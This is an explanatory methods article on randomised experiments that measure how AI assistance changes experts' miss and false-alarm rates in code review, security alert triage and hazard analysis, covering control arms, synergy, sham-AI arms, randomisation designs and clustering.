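# Experiments that measure how AI assistance changes the quality of expert safety-critical work

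## The causal question and the terms needed to state it

Experiments on AI assistance in safety-critical work compare how many serious problems experts find with and without help from an AI system. AI assistance is the system's output (a verdict, a comment, a draft, a ranking, a patch), given to an expert who makes the final decision. These experts review code, sort security alerts or look for hazards in engineered systems. Much of the method comes from medicine. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) counted 274 randomised trials of algorithm assistance, of which 149 were medical.

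### The work, and why it is hard to measure

In code review, a second developer reads a change to a program before it takes effect and either approves it or asks for corrections. On the platform GitHub, a developer submits the change as a pull request, a proposal to merge new code into the existing code. AI assistance there usually consists of written comments on the pull request, as *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (2025) describes for GitHub's own assistant.

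In security incident triage, analysts at a security operations centre decide which alerts from monitoring software need a full investigation and which they can close. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a field study in one such centre, found that analysts did this work often and repeatedly gathered evidence from several systems, but the final decision still depended on their judgement and their knowledge of the organisation.

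Engineers usually do hazard analysis before a system goes into service. They ask how a plant, a vehicle or a medical device could hurt someone, what chain of causes would lead to the harm and which safeguards would break that chain. They produce a list of hazards, and the worst error is leaving one out.

Serious problems are rare in this work, since most code changes and most alerts are harmless. An experiment can therefore run for a long time and record very few of the events it is meant to measure. Even a large medical trial can have this problem. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 103 clinical officers in Kenya looked after 9,691 patients, with or without a large language model in the records system. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the 95% confidence interval for the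 odds ratio ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data were compatible with anything from a near-halving of the odds of failure to a slight increase.

The two kinds of error also differ in their consequences. A false alarm wastes an hour or a day of somebody's time, while a miss can lead to a breach or a death. Misses are also discovered late, if at all. A vulnerability can sit in a program for years before anyone exploits it, and an analyst who closes an alert also ends the investigation that might have proved the closure wrong. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) discusses the general form of this difficulty, the selective labels problem, in which the decision itself determines which outcomes researchers can observe. In the bail hearings it studies, when a judge demands cash bail, nobody learns how that person would have behaved if released without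 it. Researchers therefore cannot rely on records of the work alone to identify errors. They need an answer key, an independently established list of what is wrong in the material.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a reviewer could check the same 100 code changes, 10 of which contain a serious defect, once without AI and once with it, each time as if seeing them for the first time. The counts below are invented.

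| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Defective changes reported | 8 | 6 |
| Defective changes let through | 2 | 4 |
| Harmless changes reported | 12 | 3 |
| Harmless changes let through | 78 | 87 |
| Miss rate | 2/10 = 20% | 4/10 = 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 12/90 = 13% | 3/90 = 3% |
| Recall | 8/10 = 80% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Precision | 8/20 = 40% | 6/9 = 67% |
| Accuracy | 86/100 = 86% | 93/100 = 93% |

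The miss rate is the share of real problems that the reviewer fails to report, and recall is the share that the reviewer does report. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the reviewer reports as problems. Precision is the share of reported items that are real problems. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right.

With AI, accuracy rises by seven points and precision also rises, but the reviewer lets four serious defects into the program instead of two. The accuracy gain comes entirely from nine fewer false alarms on harmless changes, which outweigh the two additional misses because accuracy counts both kinds of error equally. For the same reason, a reviewer who approved all 100 changes unread would score 90%, higher than the careful reviewer without AI. If a miss is more than 4.5 times as harmful as a false alarm, the reviewer does worse with AI, and it is hard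 to think of safety-critical work where the ratio is lower than that.

Overall accuracy can rise even when the miss rate also rises. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a security centre mathematically and varies how many of the system's alerts a human analyst can check. When the analyst goes from checking very few alerts to checking all of them, the false-alarm probability falls from 0.126 to 0.007. The probability of detecting an attack also falls, from 0.971 to 0.885, because the model's analyst recognises only 90% of real attacks. If one case in ten were a real attack, accuracy would rise from about 88% to about 98% while the miss rate quadrupled. The 90% figure is an assumption, so the result is not evidence about actual analysts.

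Measures of workload and speed can also improve when analysts or AI systems miss more attacks. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), which compares AI triage systems on 1,247 alerts, reports the share of alerts that each system passes to analysts and warns readers to interpret it together with the share of attacks missed. A system can always reduce analysts' workload by closing alerts about real attacks. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports verdict accuracy separately from the number of malicious emails correctly identified per minute of analyst time. An analyst could identify more malicious emails per minute and still miss a larger share of them.

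### Why the AI's own score does not answer the question

Recall and precision figures for AI systems working alone are easy to find. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), two general-purpose coding agents, with their results pooled, found 131 out of a possible 220 known vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, a recall of 60%. About two in three of their 407 reports were wrong. *SIR-Bench* (2026) reports that a triage agent missed 14 of 475 real threats and raised false alarms on 85 of 319 harmless cases. It compares the agent's 97.1% detection rate with a rough figure of 85–90% for experienced human analysts.

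The agent's benchmark score does not establish that analysts who use it will detect about 97% of defects. Suppose the expert and the AI, each working alone, would find eight of the ten defective changes but miss different ones. An expert who reports whatever either found will catch all ten, while one who reports only what both found will catch six. Recall is therefore 100% or 60% with the same benchmark score and the same unaided skill. Recall could be even lower, because an expert who sees a reassuring verdict may read less carefully, which is one route to over-reliance (accepting wrong AI output).

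The clearest measured gap of this sort comes from a study of lay people. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios to assess, using either one of three language models or whatever source they would normally use. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full scenarios directly. People using those models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. Part of the gap arose because users left symptoms out of what they told the models, and a relevant condition came up in only 66–73% of the conversations. The rest arose because users left correct suggestions out of their final answers.

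Experts should do better than this at supplying the right information and judging the models' responses, and the three models are well behind current ones. Still, Bean and colleagues cite two studies of doctors with similar results. In one, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it. In the other, physicians with a language model only marginally outperformed those without one. In both studies, the AI alone outperformed the assisted doctors.

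An AI's score on its own does not establish whether its assistance will improve or worsen the user's decisions, and this is true of weak systems as well as strong ones. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw an algorithm's bail recommendation for a random subset of arrestees. The algorithm alone tended to classify people worse than the judge did, but showing its recommendations did not change the judge's error rate. The judge went against about a quarter of the recommendations shown.

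### One change, two outcomes

The question, then, is what the same expert work would have looked like with the AI and without it. Statisticians write this with potential outcomes. For a defective change $i$, let $Y_i(1)$ be 1 if the reviewer would miss the defect with AI assistance and 0 if not, and let $Y_i(0)$ be the same thing without assistance. The effect of the AI on that one change is $Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)$, and the average effect over $n$ changes is

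$$\tau=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\{Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)\}.$$

Suppose that, of the ten defects in the example, the reviewer would miss one with or without AI, one only without AI, and three only with AI, and would catch the other five either way. The average effect of AI on the miss rate is then (3 − 1)/10, an increase of 20 percentage points, even though AI would lead the reviewer to catch one defect they would otherwise miss.

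We can never observe both columns for the same change, because the reviewer handles change $i$ either with the AI or without it, so half the table stays blank. Having the same person review the change again does not supply the missing entry, because they have already seen the change. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, gives a similar example in which a person with a headache counts as two different experimental units before and after taking aspirin, and the headache might have gone away anyway. A second reviewer cannot supply the missing entry either, because the two reviewers may differ in skill.

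Random assignment gets around the blank half by giving up on individual changes and going for the average. The experimenter picks $n_1$ of the $n$ changes at random for review with AI, leaves the other $n_0$ without, and subtracts one group's average from the other's:

$$\hat{\tau}=\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{\text{with AI}}Y_i-\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{\text{without AI}}Y_i.$$

Each change has the same chance, $n_1/n$, of landing in the AI group, regardless of how hard it is or how the AI would have handled it. Over all possible draws, the average outcome in the AI group therefore equals the average of $Y_i(1)$ over all $n$ changes, including those that went to the other group. The same holds for the group without AI and $Y_i(0)$. The expected difference between the two group averages, $\hat{\tau}$, is therefore $\tau$, which is what it means for the estimate to be unbiased. *A Primer on the Analysis of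 Randomized Experiments* (Bai, Shaikh and Tabord-Meehan, 2024) gives the formal result.

A simulation in *A First Course in Causal Inference* shows how much random assignment matters. The simulation has 500 imaginary patients and a treatment that does harm on average, with a true effect of about −0.5. When a doctor knows who would benefit and treats only those patients, the treated come out 2.17 points better than the untreated. When a doctor without that knowledge assigns treatment by coin flip, the difference is −0.55. Reviewers who switch on an AI tool only for changes that suit it resemble the first doctor, so their records will make the tool look better than it is. This is a case of confounding, where the compared groups differ in more than AI use.

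An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true effect. If the experimenter splits the ten defects evenly, the estimate has a standard deviation of 22 points under the variance formula from Bai and colleagues, slightly more than the 20-point effect. One such trial could easily show no effect, or a benefit.

The notation also makes two assumptions that may not hold with AI tools. The first is that the outcome for a change does not depend on whether the reviewer had AI for other changes. This fails if an AI comment on Monday's change teaches the reviewer what to look for on Tuesday, when the AI is off. The second is that "with AI" means the same tool throughout the experiment, which is false if the vendor updates the model halfway through. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of such experiments and found that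 changing models and spillover between groups were recurring problems.

### What a result can support

Paskov and colleagues sort such problems by the kind of validity they threaten. Construct validity is the degree to which a study's measures, tasks and conditions correspond to what the researchers claim to be studying. Internal validity is the degree to which the study's design justifies attributing the difference between groups to the AI. External validity is the degree to which the effect would hold for other experts, material and settings.

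A study can randomise well and still measure quality badly. *Helpful or Harmful? (2026)*, an experiment on repairing security flaws, counts how often developers with AI help deliver patches that pass the software's tests but leave the vulnerability in place. A study that measured only whether patches passed the tests would count those patches as successes, even if its randomisation were flawless.

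*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers a sentence pattern that exposes most overreach. The claim has to name the people and the task, the AI condition, the size of the change with its uncertainty, the human outcome, the comparison and the period. For the example it might read: among experienced reviewers of C code, assignment to this version of this tool raised the miss rate for serious defects by 20 points (with an interval), compared with review without AI, over one working day. "AI makes code review worse" cannot take that form. The quantity the sentence describes is the estimand, and the experimenter has to fix it before anything else. The remaining decisions come up roughly in this order:

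1. Which arms to run. An arm is a condition to which chance assigns people or tasks, and besides the expert alone and the expert with AI there may be a case for AI alone.
2. The unit of randomisation, meaning whether each coin toss settles the condition for a person, a task, a team or a period, and how many experts and cases that choice demands.
3. How to score the work against the answer key, and how much more a grave miss should count than a trivial one.
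4. Whether to plant defects, known problems that the experimenter puts into the material.
5. Whether to plant advice errors, wrong AI outputs that the experimenter deliberately shows to the expert.
6. What to use in place of an answer key in hazard analysis, where nobody can list everything that is wrong.
7. How long to follow the experts, given that AI use today may alter their work next month, with or without the tool.
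8. How to run the trial in live work, where people ignore their assignments.
9. What to fall back on when nobody will allow a coin toss at all.

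## Choosing the comparison: expert alone, AI alone and the two together

The effect of AI assistance is a difference between two arms, so it depends on the control arm as much as on the AI. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reviewer misses 20% of serious defects alone and 15% with an AI tool, while two reviewers who both read every change without the tool together miss 8%. The tool then lowers the miss rate by five percentage points compared with the lone reviewer but raises it by seven compared with the pair. The comparison with the pair is the relevant one for a company that wants to replace its second reviewer with the tool.

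### What to put in the control arm

Control groups vary a lot. Researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed described studies that allowed only basic internet search or non-AI tools, and others that gave the control group access to human experts or different software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers already had autocomplete before Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant. People usually add language models to the tools they already use, so "without AI" is ambiguous until the experimenter lists what the control group may use.

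| Control arm | Decision it informs |
|---|---|
| The expert with no AI and no other automated checks | Whether the expert could carry on if the tools failed |
| The expert with the usual tools and their AI features switched off | Whether to adopt AI at all |
| The expert with the AI tool already in use | Whether to move to a new tool or version |
| The expert and a second human reviewer | Whether AI can take the second reviewer's place |
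| The expert alone with more time | Whether to spend money on the tool or on longer reviews |

An organisation considering its first AI tool needs to compare experts using AI with experts who have their usual tools but no AI. If the reviewers without AI also lost their ordinary bug-finding software, the AI would look more useful than it is, because reviewers would keep that software in practice.

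The value of a second reviewer can't be calculated from one reviewer's miss rate, because it also depends on how often the two miss the same defects. If each reviewer misses 20% of defects, both will miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2) if their misses are independent and 20% if they always miss the same ones. Real pairs probably fall somewhere in between, since subtle defects are hard for everyone to spot, so the experimenter has to recruit actual pairs.

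AI comments take time to read. If assisted reviews last 40 minutes and unassisted ones 30, part of any improvement may come from the extra ten minutes with the code. The extra-time arm, in which reviewers work without AI for 40 minutes, would show how much of the improvement comes from the added time.

Comparing each new AI tool only with the previous one can hide a large total change over several years. Five upgrades that each raise the miss rate by two percentage points might all look tolerable, though together they add ten. A researcher in Paskov and colleagues' study used the phrase "boiling frog" for this kind of problem, in which the reference point shifts gradually. Including a small no-AI arm in each trial would guard against it.

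### AI alone, and two standards for the team

An experiment that compares only experts working alone with experts using AI cannot show whether the experts improved on the AI. If assistance lowers the experts' miss rate from 20% to 15% and the AI alone misses 30%, the two together miss less than either does alone. But if the AI alone misses only 5%, the experts are rejecting or overlooking correct warnings, and the next step is to find out which ones and why. The AI-alone result is therefore useful even where the law or company policy requires a human to decide.

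The AI-alone arm is also inexpensive, because it needs no experts. The experimenter runs the AI on every item and scores its output against the same answer key. In live work, the experimenter can run the AI on control cases and hide its output, which Wang and Baiocchi call silent deployment. This works well for a verdict on a security alert, because the verdict is the same whether or not anyone reads it. But a chat assistant's answer depends on what the expert asks. With no expert in this arm, the experimenter has to write the questions, and how well they are written affects the AI-alone score.

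Researchers who test the expert alone, the AI alone and the two together can judge the team by two standards. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses "human augmentation" for a team that beats the unaided human and "human-AI synergy" for a team that beats both the human alone and the AI alone. It pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The effect sizes were measured as Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, teams beat unaided humans by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but fell short of whichever was better alone, the human or the AI, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39).

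When the human alone outperformed the AI, the team beat both by an average of 0.46. When the AI alone outperformed the human, the team fell short of the AI by an average of 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues give an example in which the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy were the same across tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. They suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, synergy should get harder to achieve as AI systems overtake experts at more kinds of work.

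Those experiments mostly used systems that predate generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI only, using 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers that had almost no overlap with the earlier set. Teams again beat unaided humans, by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), and again fell short of the better of human and AI working alone, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52).

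The second figure is much less secure than the first, because only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with a score for the AI alone, which is needed to measure synergy. The shortfall shrinks to 0.20 when the analysis leaves out 8 outliers among the 54 experiments that measured it. The gain over unaided humans is also uncertain, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can be a sign of publication bias. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, and humans checked only 30 papers at each step. The outcomes mix speed, accuracy and creative quality, so neither synthesis gives an effect on miss rates.

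The stricter standard also tends to make the team look worse than it is. Both syntheses compare the team with whichever of the human and the AI scored higher in each experiment, and the higher of two noisy scores tends to be too high. If the expert and the AI are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of four points, the higher score will overstate their true level by a little over two points on average. A safer procedure is to test the team against the expert and the AI separately, and to claim synergy only if it beats both.

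Whether the expert or the AI performs better alone also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the earlier example of 100 code changes, the reviewer alone missed 2 defects and raised 12 false alarms. Suppose the AI alone misses 1 and raises 40. Counting each false alarm as one point of harm, the reviewer does better if a miss is ten times as bad (32 points against 50), but the AI does better if a miss is fifty times as bad (90 against 112). The two are equal at a ratio of 28, so the experimenter should set the ratio before deciding whether the team has to beat the reviewer or the AI.

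### How experts weigh the AI against their own evidence

A team can fall short because the expert is bad at combining the AI's good advice with their own good judgement. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) studied this by having professional radiologists assess chest X-rays. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI system's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. The clinical history improved the radiologists' assessments, but the AI predictions did not improve them on average.

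The researchers then compared the radiologists' probabilities with those of an ideal Bayesian reader who had the same information. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading, and they treated the two as independent evidence even though they overlapped. The researchers concluded that, unless these errors can be corrected, it is usually better to give a case to the radiologist alone or the AI alone than to a radiologist assisted by AI.

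Odds make the second error easy to see. Suppose a patient is as likely as not to have a disease, and the radiologist's reading and the AI's each favour it four to one. If the two readings rest on separate evidence, the odds multiply to sixteen to one, a probability of 94%. If both rest on the same shadow in the image, the AI's reading adds nothing and the probability stays at the radiologist's 80%. Similarly, if a code reviewer and an AI both judge a function harmless because of the same misleading comment, their agreement offers little more assurance than one verdict alone.

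### Judging three systems from two arms

In live work it may be impossible to let the AI decide anything alone. In the Dane County bail trial, the judge made every decision, with the algorithm's recommendation or without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues show how to compare all three systems anyway, under these conditions:

- Chance decides whether the judge sees the recommendation, and every case could go either way.
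- The arrestee does not know whether the judge saw it, so the recommendation can affect the arrestee's behaviour only through the judge's decision. This fails if the judge mentions the score in court.
- Seeing the recommendation in one case does not alter the judge's decisions in others. The researchers used only first arrests to make this more plausible.
- The algorithm produces a recommendation for every case, including those where the judge does not see it.

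The selective labels problem hides only one kind of error here. Misses are visible in both arms: the judge asks for no bail, and the person then fails to appear or commits a crime. False alarms, where the judge demands bail from someone who would have behaved, are invisible. Random assignment makes it possible to compare them all the same, because the share of people who would behave without bail is the same in both arms, apart from chance. The judge either correctly lets such a person go or raises a false alarm, so

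$$\text{FA}_{\text{with}}+\text{CR}_{\text{with}}=\text{FA}_{\text{without}}+\text{CR}_{\text{without}},$$

where FA is the share of all cases that are false alarms and CR the share that are correct releases. Rearranging gives

$$\text{FA}_{\text{with}}-\text{FA}_{\text{without}}=\text{CR}_{\text{without}}-\text{CR}_{\text{with}}.$$

Everything on the right can be observed. If correct releases make up 60% of cases without the recommendation and 63% with it, the recommendation has cut false alarms by three percentage points, even though we don't know how many there were without it.

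To evaluate the algorithm alone, the method looks at the cases where the algorithm and the judge disagreed. When the algorithm recommended bail and the judge did not demand it, the person's later behaviour shows which was right. The unknown cases are those in which the judge demanded bail against the recommendation, which were 9.4% of cases without the display and 7.4% with it. The algorithm's performance lies between two limits, found by assuming that the judge was right in all of these unknown cases or wrong in all of them. Combining the two arms can narrow this range further. An experiment with a complete answer key has no unknown cases, so it does not need these limits.

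The data covered 1,891 first arrests. The judge agreed with the algorithm's recommendation about 70% of the time without seeing it and 5.6 percentage points more often when it was shown, but neither misses nor false alarms changed significantly. The algorithm alone would have raised substantially more false alarms than the judge did.

That last finding does not carry over easily to safety-critical work. When the outcome was new violent crime, the judge alone was clearly preferable to the algorithm as long as a miss was no more than about 2.9 times as bad as a false alarm. At higher ratios, the data did not show which was better. Most safety work involves higher ratios, and an algorithm that raises many false alarms might be acceptable there.

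The same method can assess an AI system that was not part of the trial, if it can be run on the old cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the algorithm's inputs to Llama 3, an older language model, and found that, like the algorithm, it would have raised more false alarms than the judge. This result does not show how a judge would respond to Llama 3's advice. The analysis is also provisional, because it covers one judge and uses interim data from around 40% of the trial's cases.

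Ben-Michael and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of the same trial by Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), which divides arrestees into principal strata, groups defined by how a person would behave under each possible decision. "Preventable" arrestees would misbehave only if released, "risky" arrestees would misbehave whatever the judge decided, and "safe" arrestees would not misbehave either way. The analysis then estimates how the recommendation changes the judge's decisions within each group. Helpful advice would make the judge stricter with preventable arrestees and more lenient with safe ones.

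An overall miss rate counts the preventable and risky cases together, even though a stricter decision makes no difference in the risky ones. Security triage has a similar division, because an investigation can stop some intrusions, but others do their damage before the analyst has finished. Nobody sees how the same person behaves under both decisions, so the analysis needs stronger assumptions than the later method does. The three groups also leave out anyone who would misbehave only if the judge demanded bail. Imai and colleagues tested for spillover between the judge's cases and found none, though they acknowledged, according to Wang and Baiocchi, that the test may have been too weak to detect it.

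### Separating the parts of a tool

An AI review tool might rank code changes by risk, give a verdict on each one and explain the verdict. A trial with two arms produces a single effect for the whole package. Adding the parts one at a time produces more, as these invented miss rates show:

| Arm | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| No AI | 20% |
| Ranking | 13% |
| Ranking and verdict | 18% |
| Ranking, verdict and explanation | 16% |

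The complete tool lowers the miss rate by four points, so a two-arm trial comparing it with no tool would support using it. But the ranking alone lowers the miss rate by seven points. Adding the verdict raises it by five, perhaps through over-reliance, and adding the explanation lowers it by two. The company should therefore switch the verdicts off.

These arms measure the explanation's two-point effect only when reviewers also see the verdict. Testing every combination of the three parts would take eight arms, each with fewer experts and cases, and some combinations make no sense because most explanations reveal the verdict.

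Existing syntheses are a poor substitute for testing AI with and without explanations in the same experiment. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments in which the AI explained itself and those in which it did not. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over unaided humans in experiments in which the AI explained itself. Both findings compare different experiments, which also differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Vaccaro and colleagues describe their 2026 analysis of such factors as exploratory.

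### The effect of expecting AI

Experts may also work differently simply because they believe an AI is involved. In a drug trial, the control group takes a placebo so that neither group knows who has the drug. Paskov and colleagues note that this kind of blinding is often impossible with AI, because users can see that they are using it. Experimenters can still hide from the scorers which arm the work came from, but that does not remove the effect on the experts.

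In a sham-AI arm, the closest equivalent to a placebo, the experimenter could tell reviewers that an AI has ranked the code changes by risk and then show the changes in random order. Any difference between this arm and the arm without AI comes from expectation, and any difference between the real ranking and the sham comes from the ranking itself. A company deciding whether to buy a tool may be willing to count the effect of expectation, though it might fade as the novelty wears off. A researcher who wants to know how much the AI's output helps should use a sham arm to exclude that effect.

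*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) shows that a label alone can change code reviewers' behaviour. The experimenters recruited 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations, with seven years' experience on average. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. In two of the files, a comment said that an AI tool called CodeForgeAI had written certain passages. The tool did not exist, and human programmers had written all the code. The experimenters took the code from versions released before October 2021 and seeded it with faults. Some participants saw a given passage with the label and others saw it without, and the experimenters rotated the order of the files.

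An eye tracker recorded how long participants' eyes rested on each passage and how far they jumped between rests. Shorter jumps suggest closer reading rather than skimming. Participants looked longer at labelled code, by about 5 seconds (a third) for one six-line passage and about 15 seconds (60%) for a more complex 25-line passage, but very short passages showed no meaningful difference. Many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but the length of their jumps did not change, so this measure did not show closer reading.

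The experiment concerns AI as the author of the code under review, not as an adviser to the reviewer. The label also did more than tell participants that AI had written the code, because it included the prompt that had supposedly produced it. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review, five of them as a requirement to check the code against and seven as documentation, so some of the extra time may have come from having more information. A third arm that gave the same description of what the code should do, but attributed the code to a human programmer, would separate the effect of this information from the effect of believing that AI wrote the code.

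The experiment also does not show whether the label helped anyone find faults, because the experimenters did not score fault detection and told participants so in advance. An earlier eye-tracking study that Khojah and colleagues cite found that reviewers who looked longer at faulty code also found more faults, but that is a correlation, and better reviewers may know where to look. If the label does lower the miss rate, then in a trial without a sham arm, an improvement that the label alone would have produced could be mistaken for an effect of the AI tool.

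## What to randomise, and how many experts and cases are needed

After choosing the arms, the experimenter must decide what to assign to them at random: a reviewer, a single code change, a whole team, or the date on which a team gets the AI. This choice determines which differences cancel out of the comparison and how much work the trial needs. In the survey by Wang and Baiocchi, 189 of the 274 trials assigned people, 52 assigned individual decisions and 11 assigned groups of people. Another 21 did not randomise, because everyone did each task first without the AI and then with it.

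### Five ways to assign the AI

If a company with 40 code reviewers wants to test an AI tool that comments on code changes, the simplest trial gives the tool to 20 reviewers picked at random and withholds it from the other 20. Nobody works in both conditions, so nothing a reviewer learns from the AI can affect their own unassisted work. But differences in skill balance out only on average, and with 20 people per arm the best reviewers may well end up in the same arm. The company can reduce this risk by testing everyone beforehand, grouping reviewers with similar scores and randomising within each group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends this kind of blocked assignment for trials with fewer than 500 participants. The main contamination comes from control reviewers who use an AI privately or pick up tips from colleagues who have the tool.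 The design suits questions about months of use, because each person stays in one condition long enough to develop habits.

In a crossover trial, every reviewer works in both conditions. Half start with the tool, half start without it, and they swap midway. Stable differences in skill cancel out because each reviewer is compared with themselves, and varying the order cancels out anything that affects everyone in the second half, such as practice or fatigue. Reviewers can't look at the same change afresh, so each half needs a different set of changes, and the experimenter has to rotate the sets between conditions so that neither condition always gets the easier one. People who start with the AI may still take something from it into the unassisted half, which is called carry-over. A crossover therefore works best in a short laboratory study of a tool that is unlikely to teach reviewers much.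 Of the 189 trials that assigned people, 65 used a crossover.

Task-by-task assignment randomises each code change, so a reviewer might have AI comments on one change and none on the next. Both conditions occur in the same week, on the same projects and with the same people, so differences between weeks, projects and people cancel out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assigned tasks this way in its trials with experienced software developers. These trials can use few participants. Wang and Baiocchi found a median of about 28 people where decisions were randomised and about 100 where people were. But carry-over can affect every unassisted review, because reviewers keep switching between conditions. Reviewers can also bias the results if they see which changes come with AI comments before choosing which to review, so each change should be randomised after a reviewer has accepted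 it. The design suits a tool that gives a simple verdict, when the company wants to know how the tool affects the review in which it is used.

Reviewers on one team share code, standards and a chat channel, and they can read AI comments on each other's pull requests. If half the team has the tool, the other half is no longer working without AI. Wang and Baiocchi therefore suggest assigning clusters or sites when decision-makers influence each other. Assigning whole teams keeps this spillover inside each team, but the teams still differ from one another, and there are usually few of them. With six teams, there are only 20 ways to choose the three that get the tool. Even if all three do better than all the others, an exact two-sided test cannot give a p-value below 2/20, or 0.10. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect.) A trial with equal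 arms needs at least eight teams to get a p-value below 0.05.

A company that has already decided to give everyone the tool can still randomise the order in which teams get it. This staggered introduction is also called a stepped wedge:

| Teams | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No AI | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| B | No AI | No AI | AI | AI | AI |
| C | No AI | No AI | No AI | AI | AI |
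| D | No AI | No AI | No AI | No AI | AI |

Each team provides its own baseline, so stable differences between teams cancel out. A before-and-after comparison would mix the tool's effect with the effects of everything else that changed over the five months, such as a major release in month 4. Comparing teams within the same month avoids this, but only months 2 to 4 include both teams with the tool and teams without it. Teams still waiting may hear about the tool from the others or change their habits in anticipation. By month 4, the teams with AI also differ in how long they have had it, so a single estimate of AI's effect combines beginners with experienced users. The design makes most sense when a company can't install the tool everywhere at once, since drawing lots for the order then adds almost no work. Only two of the 274 trials used this design.

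### Why 400 reviews can be worth 143

Suppose that each of the 40 reviewers in the first design reviews ten defective changes. The 400 results are not independent, because more careful reviewers will tend to do better on all ten of their reviews. This similarity between results from the same source is called clustering.

The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between reviewers. At $\rho=0$, a reviewer's result on one change doesn't help predict their result on the next, while at $\rho=1$ it predicts their other nine results exactly, so those nine reviews add no information. If the average miss rate is 20%, a $\rho$ of 0.2 means reviewers' individual miss rates have a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points.

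When one reviewer does $m$ reviews, and a single review has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of that reviewer's average is

$$\rho\sigma^2+\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{m}=\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance compared with independent reviews. With ten reviews each and $\rho=0.2$, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 400 reviews provide as much information as 400/2.8, or about 143, independent reviews.

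Treating the reviews as independent makes the results look much more certain than they are. If the miss rate is about 20%, this analysis gives the difference between arms a standard error of 4 percentage points, when the correct figure is 6.7. If the tool had no effect, the analysis would still produce a statistically significant result about 24% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

Extra reviews by the same people add little information. With 40 reviewers, doubling the reviews per person from 10 to 20 raises the information only from the equivalent of 143 independent reviews to 167, whereas doubling the number of reviewers to 80 raises it to 286. However many reviews they do, 40 reviewers cannot provide more information than 200 independent reviews, because each reviewer contributes at most the equivalent of $1/\rho = 5$.

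The design effect is even larger when whole teams are randomised. If ten teams each complete 200 reviews, a correlation within teams ($\rho$) of only 0.05 gives a design effect of about 11, so the 2,000 results carry about as much information as 183 independent ones. Experimenters therefore need a rough estimate of $\rho$ to plan a trial, which is one reason why *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers publish it.

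The correlation between reviews by the same person becomes an advantage when each reviewer works in both arms. If each of the 40 reviewers does five reviews with the tool and five without, differences in skill between reviewers cancel out, and only the remaining 80% of the variance matters. The 400 reviews then give as much precision as 400/0.8, or 500, independent ones, which is three and a half times as many as when each reviewer works in only one arm. This calculation assumes that working in one arm doesn't affect a reviewer's later work in the other, and that the tool helps every reviewer equally. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true.

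### Cases are a sample too

The company doesn't want to know only how its 40 reviewers did on a particular set of changes. It wants to know how reviewers like these will do on next year's changes. Both the people and the changes are samples, so the analysis has to allow for the luck of the draw in both. A common way to do this is a mixed model, which for reviewer $i$ and change $j$ might be

$$\log\frac{P(\text{miss}_{ij})}{1-P(\text{miss}_{ij})}=\alpha+\beta A_{ij}+u_i+v_j,$$

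where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if the reviewer had the AI and 0 if not, and $\beta$ is the effect of the AI on the log odds of a miss. The terms $u_i$ and $v_j$ are random effects. They represent how error-prone this reviewer is and how hard this change is, and the model treats each as a draw from a wider population.

This model is still too simple because it assumes that the AI helps equally on every change. A tool might be excellent at spotting unchecked user input but useless at spotting interference between two processes. If six of the eight changes in a trial involved unchecked input, the tool would look better than it is. The full model therefore also lets the AI's effect vary between reviewers and between changes.

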